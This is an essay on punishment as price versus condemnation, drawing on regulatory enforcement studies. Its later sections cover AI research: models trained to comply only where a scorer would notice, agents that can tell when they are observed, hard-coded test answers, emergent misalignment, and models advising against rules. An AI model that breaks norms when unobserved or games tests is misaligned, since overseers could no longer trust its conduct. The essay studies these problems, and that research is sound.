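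On its own, the $500,000 civil penalty would look like a price, and a low one, since the filter costs much more. On the pyramid, the regulator threatens to prosecute if the manager pays and the leak continues, whereas a shop doesn't threaten a customer for buying the same thing twice. Her earlier warnings also make it hard for him to claim that he thought he was paying for permission. He could still be a bad man in Holmes's sense, who adds up the cost of all six steps and buys the filter because the total is too high. The pyramid would then stop the leak without persuading him that it was wrong.

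Sanctions that cost a company more don't always express more blame. A conviction expresses blame most clearly, while closure costs more but need not express any, just as the state can suspend the driving licence of someone who has seizures without blaming them. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to be able to close businesses partly because some owners respond to neither money nor duty. Some inspectors told Braithwaite about nursing-home owners who resented the government so much that they let it shut them down.

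Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, the state makes firms write their own rules, which it approves and enforces. After that it imposes its own rules, at first with discretion over punishment and finally with automatic punishment. This gives an industry association a reason to discipline members whose cheating could bring stricter rules for everyone.

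### Why persuasion needs a credible top

Chester Bowles, who had worked at the American agency that controlled prices during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. This was an official's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a severe sanction both frightens cheats and assures honest firms that their competitors won't profit by cheating.

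The threat of a severe sanction isn't credible if the regulator has no milder ones. Some agencies can do little except withdraw a licence, and no government will take a television station off the air for a minor breach. The station's managers know this, so they can ignore the threat. Becker similarly worried that juries refuse to convict when the penalty is enormous.

Small fines work poorly without a serious threat behind them. Ayres and Braithwaite criticised the American workplace safety agency for constantly imposing "flea-bite" fines, which annoyed cooperative firms without frightening the others. Parents in Haifa likewise had little to fear beyond a small fine.

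Ayres and Braithwaite favored the "benign big gun", an agency with enormous powers that it hardly ever uses. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite had earlier studied 96 Australian regulators and found a group of agencies like this. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over a bank or seize gold, but relied on persuasion. The study could not show whether these agencies achieved their aims, so we can't use it to determine whether firms obeyed them because of those powers.

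Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to keep punishment in the background because threats can weaken a person's own reasons for obeying. They cite a review of more than 50 psychological studies, which found that people who felt controlled by rewards, deadlines or surveillance were often less motivated once these were removed. Much of the evidence they cite comes from children and college students, and managers may react differently.

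### Nursing homes

Toni Makkai and Braithwaite tested the theory on Australian nursing homes in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994). They grouped inspection teams by how the inspectors thought they should respond to homes that broke the rules. Some believed in reintegrative shaming, some in tolerance and understanding, and some had a more stigmatising attitude. The researchers then looked at how each home's compliance changed after the inspection.

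Compliance rose significantly in homes visited by reintegrative teams and fell by about as much in homes visited by stigmatising teams. Homes with tolerant inspectors came in between. This is encouraging for expressive theories, because respectful disapproval worked better than kindness without disapproval. The benefit was larger where the home and the inspectors depended on each other, and shaming had no effect where they didn't, as Massaro might have expected.

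The study relied on inspectors' own accounts of their approach, which may not match what they said to managers. If the same inspectors rated the homes afterwards, forgiving inspectors may have been more willing to report an improvement.

The results of a related study are harder to explain with the pyramid. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations (nursing homes) and compared their answers with compliance records. They found some evidence that homes complied better when executives thought inspectors would detect a breach, but none that the likelihood or severity of sanctions made a difference. For *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) followed homes inspected between 1988 and 1990 and again found partial support for the importance of detection.

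This is a problem for Becker, who treated severity as a substitute for certainty, and it does not support the claim that a taller pyramid works better. But regulators could impose only a narrow range of sanctions on nursing homes, so the study could not show how executives would have reacted to a much more serious threat.

### Tax offenders

Murphy and Harris sent questionnaires to a random sample of 1,250 Australians whom the tax office had caught investing in illegal avoidance schemes, and received 652 usable replies. People who thought the tax office had treated them respectfully and would let them put the matter behind them were less likely to report evading tax or becoming more defiant afterwards. The correlation was −0.21, where 0 means no connection and −1 a perfect negative one.

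Anger seemed to explain part of this. People who felt stigmatised were much more likely to want to get even with the tax office, and those who wanted to get even reported more evasion. Contrary to Braithwaite's prediction, people who said they felt ashamed were no more compliant than others. People who wanted to put matters right evaded less, though only one question measured that wish.

Treatment and emotions together accounted for just 7% of the variation in reported evasion. Respondents answered all the questions in one survey, so people who already disliked the tax office may have remembered its conduct as harsh and also described themselves as defiant. The questions about reintegration mostly concerned respect and trust, so a high score might mean that the respondent had noticed no disapproval at all.

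Michael Wenzel's experiment with 2,052 Australian small-business taxpayers gives better evidence of cause and effect, though for milder disobedience. They had all missed a deadline for a tax form, and Wenzel randomly varied the reminder they received. The standard letter emphasised penalties. One alternative told them respectfully that they had not met their obligations, and another explained why the tax office was pursuing them. Both alternatives led more people to send in the form than the standard letter did, and resulted in fewer complaints.

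Both experiments suggest that giving reasons makes a penalty more effective, even though the £2 fine for late arrivals had worked better with a retributive explanation. That explanation covered why lateness was wrong, whereas the standard tax letter mainly described the consequences for the recipient.

### The Canberra experiments

Between 1995 and 2000, researchers in Canberra compared ordinary courts with conferences designed around reintegrative shaming. At a conference, the offender and people close to him meet those affected by the offence, discuss the harm and agree how he should make up for it.

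Sherman, Strang and Woods analysed almost 1,300 offenders in four experiments in *Recidivism Patterns in the Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments (RISE)* (2000). The researchers randomly assigned cases to a conference or to court. People caught together for the same offence counted as one case, so they received the same treatment (CrimeSolutions, *Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments*).

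| Offence | Reoffending after a conference, compared with court |
|---|---|
| Violence by young people | 38 fewer offences a year per 100 offenders |
| Drink-driving | About 4 more offences a year per 100 offenders |
| Property crime by juveniles | No difference |
| Shoplifting by juveniles | No fall comparable to that for violence |

The figures for violence and drink-driving come from *Reintegrative shaming of violence, drink-driving and property crime*. The fall in violence is large, but the theory predicted less reoffending in general, and only one of four experiments clearly supported it. Violence may differ because violent offenders can face their victims and be forgiven, whereas drunk drivers stopped by the police have usually not hurt anyone.

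The experiments also compared conferences with courts, which isn't quite the same as comparing reintegrative with stigmatising shaming, since a judge can be respectful and an angry relative at a conference can be contemptuous. *Experiments in Restorative Policing* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2001) found that offenders benefited from conferences, but often not much more than from court. *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice* (Harris, 2006) used interviews with 720 of the drink-drivers and found that disapproval predicted shame-related emotions, though in a more complicated way than the theory had suggested.

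### Parker's compliance trap

Reintegrative shaming assumes that the offender can come to agree that he did wrong. The tax office in Murphy and Harris's case had trouble getting that agreement. It told tens of thousands of people by letter that they had invested mainly to avoid tax and had two weeks to pay. The average bill was reportedly more than A$75,000. Many recipients replied that accountants and financial planners had sold them the schemes as a legitimate way to pay less tax, and they resented the suggestion that they were tax cheats.

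The taxpayers set up funds to fight the tax office in court, and most refused to pay. A parliamentary committee criticised the office's heavy-handed tactics, and the office eventually waived the penalties and interest. By treating people as cheats, the office had helped to create an organised group that rejected its authority, much as Braithwaite's theory predicts.

Christine Parker described a more general form of the problem in *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), which examined how Australia's competition regulator dealt with cartels. She argued that even when companies can't afford a fine large enough to deter them, a skilful regulator can combine its penalties with moral judgment, so that business people come to see price-fixing as wrong. But this requires political support for the view that price-fixing is seriously wrong, and she thought Australia lacked that support.

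Without that support, the regulator has two bad options. If it insists on blame, firms feel unfairly stigmatised, become less committed to obeying the law, and may lobby politicians to weaken the regulator. If it avoids blame, it can do little except impose a penalty that firms can treat as a price. Parker expected most regulators to avoid conflict by enforcing the law softly and ineffectively.

Parliament could try to supply the moral message by making the conduct a crime, as Australia later did with cartels. A year after the change, researchers surveyed 567 business people whose work could bring them into contact with the law, and interviewed 25 who had already faced civil proceedings. Competition Policy International's *Education Before Enforcement?* reports that the research cast doubt on the assumption that criminalisation would deter business people or persuade them morally. Parker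 (2013) likewise questioned whether business people know the law, expect to be caught and calculate as the policy assumed.

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* considers whether people support what a law requires, accept the legislature's authority, and agree with how the law assigns guilt. Managers who support a rule against dumping waste may still sincerely think the blame undeserved if American law convicts their company because of one disobedient employee. Escalating enforcement against them would probably make them angrier.

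### Rare escalation, staged remorse and grave offences

Critics can reasonably suspect that many regulators never move far up the pyramid. In the 1980s Keith Hawkins found that British water inspectors had only trivial fines to back them up, so they hinted at the humiliation of a court appearance and hoped nobody would test the threat. In 1987 the head of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, supposedly a powerful regulator, undermined its image by calling it a "toothless tiger" because of gaps in the law.

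Ayres and Braithwaite can reply that if the pyramid works, regulators will rarely need to escalate. A low number of prosecutions could therefore mean either that the pyramid is working or that regulators are timid. A better test is to track what happens to firms that keep offending after a warning. If a factory has received six warning letters and still has no filter, its manager has good reason to think that nothing worse will happen.

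Managers can also learn to look sorry. One nursing-home inspector told Braithwaite that she began by saying everyone in the room cared about the residents, though she knew some managers cared mainly about profit. "But what are they going to say?" she asked, since none of them could openly disagree. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this as a strength, because a manager who has agreed to improve care may feel bound to do it.

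A false apology matters little to the regulator if she bases her forgiveness on whether the manager has fitted the filter. She can also remember how he behaved and trust him less next time. Duff would be less satisfied, because a new filter doesn't show that the manager has repented.

The pyramid is hardest to defend when a first offence is very serious. If the leak had killed 20 people, a friendly visit and a request to buy a filter would suggest that the state cared more about the manager's cooperation than about the dead. Ayres and Braithwaite partly allowed for this. They thought sanctions should match the seriousness of the offence as well as the firm's attitude, and that the state might need to punish the most serious one-off offences without trying persuasion first.

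The regulator must therefore sometimes decide where to start based on the gravity of the offence, and tit-for-tat provides no threshold for how grave it has to be. A theory of condemnation is more helpful because it covers what the company deserves blame for as well as what will make it cooperate. Starting with a prosecution is still compatible with reintegrative shaming, which requires respect and eventual forgiveness but not leniency. A court could convict the company, describe what it did to the people who died, and let it regain the community's trust once it had made amends. If the manager fitted the filter the next morning, that might justify a smaller fine, but the trial would still be necessary.

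## Whether a training penalty can teach an AI more than a price

An inspector who fines a factory manager for a leak can first tell him why it was wrong, and he can argue with her. When developers penalise an AI system in training, they usually just assign a low number to what it did. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that such a number can teach a norm only as a price for breaking it.

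### How reward training works

A language model has a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how likely it is to give each possible response. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict human writing. In reinforcement learning, they then let the model attempt tasks and score each attempt. The score, or reward, may come from a person, a program or another model. A training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely, and then the model tries again.

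Suppose an AI agent negotiates deals by email for a company. At first, it asks permission before sharing a colleague's private message half the time, and forwards the message without asking the other half. The trainers give it a reward of 1 for asking and −1 for forwarding without asking. After one round it might ask slightly more than half the time, and after thousands of rounds it might almost always ask.

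A driver who gets a ticket decides whether to drive differently. A model doesn't decide how to respond to its reward, because the training program uses that number to change the model's dispositions directly. Many systems also have a training cut-off. As *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out, such a system only acts on what it has already learned, while people go on learning from feedback all their lives.

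### The argument from price

The core of the argument by Baum and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Reward training affects whether a model follows a norm only by rewarding or penalising the behaviour that trainers score.
2. A reward can represent a norm only as a cost of breaking it. It can't remove an option from those the model weighs.
3. So a model that learns a norm this way will break it whenever the gain is larger than the cost.
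4. Training charges the cost only when the scorer notices a violation.
5. So a model that complies only where it would be caught pays no more than a model that always complies.
6. Some tasks can be completed only by breaking the norm unnoticed. On those tasks the model that complies only where it would be caught earns more, so training makes that kind of model more likely.

Baum and colleagues use "price" more broadly than Cooter, who would call a penalty for a forbidden act a sanction. They mean any drawback that an agent weighs against what it stands to gain. In effect, they expect reward training to produce Holmes's bad man.

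They contrast this with a norm that stops a gain from counting as a reason. An agent that respects confidentiality sees closing a deal as no reason at all to disclose a private message, so it does not weigh the deal's value against the downside of disclosure. Anderson and Pildes's expressive rules work in the same way.

Such a norm can still have exceptions. If the message reveals a threat to somebody's life, the agent may be right to pass it on for that person's safety, but not for the sake of the deal. Baum and colleagues also accept that prices are good enough for some norms. Most people tolerate a driver who occasionally speeds because he is late and pays the fine.

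Designers who write an agent's rules by hand can choose whether to forbid an action or penalize it. In Tummala and Inclezan (2025), *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, a simulated self-driving car can run in modes that reject every plan containing a forbidden action. For emergencies, it can instead compare plans that break rules and choose the one with the fewest penalty points. Failing to stop for pedestrians and driving 20 mph over the limit each carried 3 penalty points at first, so the designers had to refine the scale to make the car treat them differently. According to Baum and colleagues, reward training doesn't give developers the option of excluding an action.

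### When the penalty is too small

Suppose the email agent can close a deal only by disclosing a private message. It receives a reward of 10 for closing the deal, a penalty of 50 if the scorer notices the disclosure, and nothing if it keeps the message private. Like the factory that dumps waste, the agent keeps the reward for the deal even if it is caught.

Suppose disclosure secures a deal worth 10 and draws a penalty of 50 when the scorer detects it. If the scorer detects 10% of disclosures, the expected penalty is 5 and disclosure earns 5 on average. At 50%, the expected penalty is 25 and disclosure loses 15. The agent breaks even at 20%. But if the deal is worth 100, the agent comes out 50 ahead even when the scorer detects every disclosure, so better detection can't remove the incentive to disclose.

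The table gives the total reward over 100 such deals for agents with three fixed ways of behaving.

| | Deal worth 10, detection 10% | Deal worth 10, detection 50% | Deal worth 100, detection certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never discloses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always discloses | 500 | −1,500 | 5,000 |
| Discloses only when the scorer won't notice | 900 | 500 | 0 |

Raising detection from 10% to 50% makes constant disclosure a bad policy, but selective disclosure still scores higher than keeping every secret. To disclose selectively, an agent has to know when the scorer will detect a disclosure, and Baum and colleagues cite evidence that current agents can often tell when they are being observed.

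Trainers who see the agent disclose messages for deals worth 100 can raise the penalty above 100. But they can't adjust it for gains that never come up in training, and an agent at work may meet much larger ones. Trainers could also keep two scores and compare task success only between agents that follow the norm equally well. Baum and colleagues grant that this strict ranking would stop a large gain from outweighing the norm, but reply that practical methods only approximate it and that the score for following the norm would still miss violations nobody noticed.

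A simpler remedy is to reward the agent for admitting that it can't close the deal properly. If an honest report earned 8 instead of nothing, an unnoticed disclosure would earn only 2 more. But agents that earn almost as much for stopping may give up on deals they could have closed honestly, which is why developers train them to persist. Baum and colleagues expect easing this pressure to make violations rarer but not impossible.

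### Whether the model weighs the penalty at all

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that agents trained by reward will not normally aim at it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as recognising litter and picking it up, but need not create any thoughts about the button. Similarly, if the room had blue walls, we wouldn't expect the robot to start caring about them. Evolution likewise favoured people who passed on their genes, without making this their main aim.

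On this view, the email agent might have learned not to consider disclosure at all, much as most adults don't consider hitting a colleague who annoys them. It would then never weigh the penalty against the gain, so a deal worth 100 would not lead it to disclose. Turner allows, however, that some agents may come to value reward, and he says he hasn't worked out what changes when developers start with a language model that has already learned from human writing.

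Baum and colleagues can reply that their claim is about which behaviour training favours, not how every model will turn out. They don't assume that the agent wants reward, because wanting to finish its task is enough. Turner's account supports their point about detection. If the agent discloses a message without being detected and closes the deal, the reward strengthens whatever led it to disclose, whether or not the agent weighed its options.

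But a reward can reinforce disclosure only if the agent discloses a message during training. Turner notes that real learners don't try everything, which is one reason people don't become addicted to drugs they have never taken. An agent that already keeps secrets when reward training begins may rarely make an unnoticed disclosure for training to reinforce. The table therefore shows which way training pushes, but not how far it moves a particular model, and Baum and colleagues accept this limit. Their claim that a large enough gain will defeat the norm is more open to objection, because it assumes that the agent counts breaking the norm as a loss and weighs it against the gain.

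### Models that receive reasons

Developers also give models written principles, often with an explanation of why they matter. Such an explanation resembles the notice that told latecomers how much inconvenience they caused. Baum and colleagues agree that developers can change what an agent does by editing its instructions, without retraining it. But they argue that reward training still shapes how the agent acts on those instructions. One agent may treat a confidentiality rule as binding while another follows it only when that benefits it. Both behave the same way wherever the scorer would notice a breach, so penalties can't distinguish between them.

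This reply shows that reward doesn't distinguish the two agents, but it doesn't show that the reasons had no effect. A model learns to follow arguments largely from human writing, before reward training begins, and the first premise doesn't cover that stage.

Baum and colleagues concede that their argument about prices doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers or from documents explaining the norms, because this training attaches no penalty to violations. Developers can therefore accept the whole argument about reward and still hope to teach norms through supervised fine-tuning.

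They maintain that the problem of detection remains, because the examples and documents reveal nothing about unnoticed conduct. That is only partly true, since a document can describe a clerk who keeps a secret even though nobody would ever have noticed if she hadn't, and explain why she was right to. But the document can't show whether a model trained on her story will do the same.

### A constraint that nobody can verify

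A model might also learn to rule out some actions even though its training never specifically rewarded this. Baum and colleagues concede that something like a constraint could form inside the network. Always keeping secrets is simpler than working out each time whether anyone will notice a disclosure, and networks may tend to learn simple rules. But an agent that keeps every secret earns less on deals where it could have profited from an unnoticed disclosure.

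Their main reply is that nobody could confirm such a constraint by watching the model, because a test that registers every disclosure is itself a situation in which disclosure gets noticed. Failing the test reveals something about an agent, but an agent may pass only because it recognised the test. Researchers can also look for the constraint inside the network, but Baum and colleagues think such methods can't yet settle the matter, partly because researchers often check them against the same observed behaviour.

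This reply supports a weaker conclusion than the claim in the paper's subtitle that training of this kind "cannot instill norms". If a constraint may form, training might instil a norm without anyone being able to prove it. The lack of proof is still a serious problem for a company deciding whether to trust the agent with its email.

For the most important norms, Baum and colleagues would take the choice away from the agent. Software outside the model would hold any message to an unauthorised recipient until a person approved it. Among the traditional aims of punishment, this comes closest to incapacitation. It works even if the agent understands nothing about confidentiality, but less well if the agent paraphrases a secret in a message it is allowed to send.

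### Whether an AI can be blamed

We trust a colleague we can't watch all day partly because she would have to answer for a breach. Baum and colleagues think this reason doesn't apply to a trained model, because the model has no lasting interests that a sanction could affect. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, add the problem of identity, since a developer can copy or slightly alter a model at almost no cost and a sanctioned "Model A" might come back as "Model A.1" with a clean record.

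Duff's account of censure also requires an offender who can understand the blame and respond to it. A training penalty doesn't address the model. Written criticism comes closer to censure, since a language model can answer it, apologise and behave differently for the rest of the conversation. But a model that has learned from millions of human apologies could produce a good one without accepting any blame.

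The law might blame an AI without settling what goes on inside it. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) begins with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week in an online market. In 2015 Swiss police seized the program along with the Ecstasy and Hungarian passport it had bought. People had set up the project, so there was somebody to prosecute. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in cases where an AI does something that would be a crime for a person, but no identifiable human deserves criminal blame.

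They consider three ways to make an AI eligible for punishment.

| Legal approach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Attribute a developer's, owner's or user's guilty state of mind to the AI | In the hardest cases no human has one |
| Create offences that require no guilty state of mind | Punishing without fault may weaken the condemnation that punishment expresses |
| Define intention and knowledge by how the AI behaves | Courts may need difficult and expensive expert evidence |

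Under the behavioural definition, a court could ask whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian was adjusting its course to make the collision more likely. If so, the court might treat the collision as intentional. Abbott and Sarch think legal culpability in criminal law depends mainly on whether conduct shows too little regard for interests the law protects, and that an AI able to take account of those interests could show too little regard for them. They don't claim that the AI would also be morally responsible.

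An AI that met this test could be publicly denounced even if it could not take part in the exchange Duff wants. Convicting it might reassure victims that the state takes their rights seriously, and destroying it could give its owners a reason to be more careful. But Abbott and Sarch worry that a conviction would also suggest that an AI is a responsible actor equal to a human being, which could encourage claims that it has rights. They conclude that punishing AI is coherent in theory but unjustified, because modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks.

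Civil liability can compensate victims, but they may still want somebody to blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want somebody to blame but nobody deserves it. He cites psychological studies in which people punish according to blameworthiness, even when they say they care more about deterrence. He doubts that robots have the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers may not deserve blame either, because a learning system can act in ways they could not foresee, and each member of a large team may have contributed only a little.

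People might fill the gap by blaming the robot anyway. In a 2006 experiment that Danaher describes, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy and less when it explained its actions. He thinks blaming the robot would only trick us into believing we had found a culprit. It would also tempt companies to design robots that deflect blame from the company. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the desire for retribution itself, arguing that we should examine where our retributive intuitions come from before we let them guide us.

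Danaher also considers holding senior managers responsible for their robots, as military commanders are for their troops, although he sees pitfalls in this. Managers can at least understand blame and change what the company does. If Baum and colleagues are right, some of the harm is also easier to foresee than Danaher's argument assumes. A developer can predict that penalising only the disclosures it notices will leave others unpunished, even if it can't predict which message an agent will disclose. A developer that releases the agent without further safeguards may deserve some of the blame.

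## Experiments on AI systems given fines, changed framings and reasons

To test whether a model can learn more from a penalty that expresses condemnation than from one that doesn't, researchers would have to penalise models in training and vary what the penalty conveys. So far they have studied three related questions: how a trained model acts when its instructions mention a fine, whether the framing of bad behaviour in training changes what a model learns, and whether models learn more from examples that give reasons.

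### Buying toner under an environmental rule

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gave twelve language models the role of purchasing assistant at an invented company. An employee needed printer toner and asked which of five suppliers to use. Two suppliers held ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management, and the cheaper one charged $5,200. The other three had no certificate but had better reviews, delivered sooner and charged as little as $2,800. The prompt included an instruction to keep costs down and a description of a state regulation about certified suppliers.

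In one version, the state required companies to use certified suppliers. In a neutral version, the state had "enacted" a regulation covering purchases from uncertified suppliers. A third version added that following the regulation was not mandatory. The researchers also varied the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit.

Complying cost the company an extra $2,400, so by Becker's condition a company that cares only about money should comply only if the expected fine is higher. The table shows how often two of the models recommended a certified supplier. The expected fines assume audit probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, which the researchers used for analysis but did not show the models.

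| Audit and fine in the prompt | Expected fine | Gemini 3 Flash, certificate required | Gemini 3 Flash, certificate optional | Grok 4.1 Fast, certificate required | Grok 4.1 Fast, certificate optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | – | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| "Unlikely but possible", $2,400 | $480 | 34% | 2% | 100% | 4% |
| "Possible", $4,800 | $2,400 | 86% | 12% | 100% | 32% |
| "Likely", $7,200 | $5,760 | 100% | 18% | 100% | 68% |

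When the state required certified suppliers, adding a small fine cut compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 100% to 34%, and a large fine restored it to 100%. Compliance by another Google model, Gemma 4 31B, fell to 48% with the small fine and recovered with the large one. This resembles the pattern in the Haifa day-care centres, where a small fine was followed by more lateness.

Most conditions had only 25 trials per model, so a model that complies half the time could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. Gemini's fall is too large to be due to chance, and its score fell about as far when the researchers replaced "requires" with "mandates" or "must use". Smaller changes, such as Mistral Small's fall from 96% to 84%, may be due to chance.

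Five of the twelve models, including Grok and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, always obeyed the requirement whatever the fine. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in every model. More models were sensitive to a small fine under the neutral wording, where Grok's compliance fell from 60% to 8% and Kimi K2.5's from 93% to 40%.

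### A fine or news of weak enforcement

Every prompt that mentioned a fine also described the chance of an audit. Gemini may have treated the fine as a price, or it may have inferred from this chance that the state hardly enforced the rule. The Haifa study has the same ambiguity.

In another condition, an employee told the assistant that audits in the area almost never happened, and in some trials the prompt mentioned no fine. Under the neutral wording, MiniMax M2.7 complied 25% of the time when given this information, compared with 77% without it. Llama 4 Maverick's compliance fell from 96% to 60%, while GPT-OSS stayed at or near 100%. So news of weak enforcement can reduce compliance even when there is no fine to treat as a price. The comparison is imperfect because the news came from an employee who seemed to want the cheaper toner.

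The columns for optional certificates are better evidence on price, because Cooter meant a payment for something optional when he wrote of a price. Grok faced the same $2,400 fine and the same unlikely audit in both versions, but it complied 100% of the time when the state required certificates and 4% when they were optional. At least for Grok, the prohibition mattered far more than the payment. But prohibiting an act is not the same as blaming someone for it, and the optional version explicitly told the assistant that it could use any supplier.

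The models also do not simply minimise expected cost. With optional certificates and a likely fine of $7,200, the certified supplier was cheaper on average, but Gemini recommended it only 18% of the time.

Okamoto and colleagues also had a company tell its assistant to treat fines as prices, through a board policy that made cutting costs the top priority and counted fines as part of the cost of a purchase. Qwen 3.5 Flash had complied at least 84% of the time under the neutral wording. With the policy, it never complied when the fine was small or absent, and complied 4% of the time with a medium fine and 76% with a large one. This is close to what Becker would expect of a company. Gemini never complied under the policy, even when the large fine made the uncertified supplier a bad bargain.

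In all of these trials, the company would have paid the fine and the assistant would have lost nothing. The assistant was like an employee deciding whether his firm should risk a penalty, so the experiment shows how models advise others about fines, not how they respond to being punished themselves.

### Whether blaming words matter

Okamoto and colleagues changed what the payment was called but kept its size and the chance of an audit the same. With a medium fine and the neutral wording, Gemini complied as follows.

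| Name of the payment | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Fine | 64% |
| Surcharge | 60% |
| Penalty | 48% |
| Fee | 44% |
| Charge | 28% |

The researchers conclude that market words weaken compliance in models that tend to treat fines as prices. The gap between "fine" and "charge" fits this, but "surcharge" is also a market word and produced almost as much compliance as "fine". "Penalty", which sounds at least as disapproving as "fine", produced less. With about 25 trials for each word, much of this ordering could be chance. The differences nearly disappeared when the fine was large, and several models showed no sensitivity to the choice of word.

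None of the five words states that anyone did wrong, so this tests labels more than condemnation. Another set of prompts came closer to blame. In one, local groups had criticised companies that didn't use certified suppliers. In another, a business newspaper had named some of these companies. A third mentioned only that competitors had begun to require certificates. With no fine, the models complied on average 94% of the time when the prompt mentioned the local groups, 92% when it mentioned the newspaper article and 80% when it mentioned the competitors. They complied 69% of the time when the prompt gave only the neutral description of the state rule.

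Public criticism therefore seems to have affected the models more than a plain report of what other firms do. Its effect relative to law is unclear, because one passage in the paper implies that the criticism replaced the state rule and another implies that the criticism was added to the rule. The newspaper prompt also said that the company's publicity staff had asked departments to be thoughtful, which a model could take as an instruction.

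News of someone else's punishment also had a large effect. Under the neutral wording with a small fine, the researchers told the assistant that the company's Austin office had just paid $4,800 for using an uncertified supplier. Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%, while GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, hardly changed. This may be what Feinberg called vindication of the law. But the news also gave the models a simpler reason to comply, since it showed that audits happen and mentioned a fine twice the one in the rule.

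### Sanctions between agents

Economists often study punishment with a public goods game, in which players can keep their money or put it into a shared pot that benefits everybody. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven AI agents play for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them equally. Each round, the agents chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish each other. One token spent on punishment took three from the punished agent.

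| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Rounds spent in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Agents that chose a group with sanctions did not necessarily cooperate. At the medium reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but contributed little more than half its tokens, whereas Llama contributed nearly all of its tokens and punished very little. The experiment can't show whether sanctions raise cooperation, because the agents chose their own groups instead of being assigned at random. These models are also old, and the newest ones may play differently.

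The effect of punishment may also be harder to measure in models than in people. Human contributions usually fall from round to round, and punishment can stop the fall. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions from Qwen 2.5 models of every size stayed level or rose, so there may be no decline for punishment to prevent.

In the public goods game, agents could see who had contributed what, so they could at least guess what a punishment was for. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent without this information. The agent joined a group that discussed difficult exam questions and followed an arbitrary hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others answered only "No response." The newcomer could see earlier discussions, and it would have scored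 better on the questions if it had learned the rule and gained access to the others' reasoning.

Newcomers given only a record of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a powerful model. They did better when the researchers added a separate step for working out and applying the group's norms. But they then copied irrelevant habits of the other agents too, and kept doing so when the researchers penalised it. A newcomer could learn from a bare sanction that it had done something wrong, but not what it had done wrong. A ban on sharing private messages should be easier to infer than the "brimble" rule, because models are trained on a great deal of text about confidentiality.

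### Changing what bad behaviour means in training

The models in these experiments had already finished training, and only their prompts changed. Inoculation prompting changes the prompts during training instead. Suppose developers train a model on example solutions to coding problems, and some of the solutions cheat by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The model will learn to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the developers add an explicit request for a cheating solution to each training prompt, then leave the request out when people use the model.

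*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique in four settings. In one, the examples were maths problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn to agree with users as well as to do maths. Across the four settings, inoculated models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and still learned most of the intended skill. Irrelevant changes to the prompts had a much smaller effect.

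An expressive theorist could say the instruction changes what the act means. Feinberg's soldier who fires across a border without orders shows something about himself that a soldier under orders does not. Similarly, a model that cheats on request is obeying, so it may learn nothing about being a cheat.

Wichers and colleagues explain the result without appealing to meaning. If a model already cheats when asked, training on cheating barely has to change it. In support, they found that the instructions that made the original model misbehave most were generally the best at inoculating it, though the correlation was noisy. The two explanations are compatible, but theirs would hold even if the model did not understand wrongdoing.

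Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general, also provides evidence that framing matters. Jan Betley and others trained models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis. When users in the training examples requested the same insecure code for teaching, the models seemed to behave normally.

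Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this second result was partly misleading. They retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version, which gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers put the same questions in a prompt about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost none in either case.

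Inoculation had similar lasting effects. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. As expected, the instruction brought out bad behaviour when reused after training. But so did harmless instructions, such as one describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking", which had no such effect on the original model.

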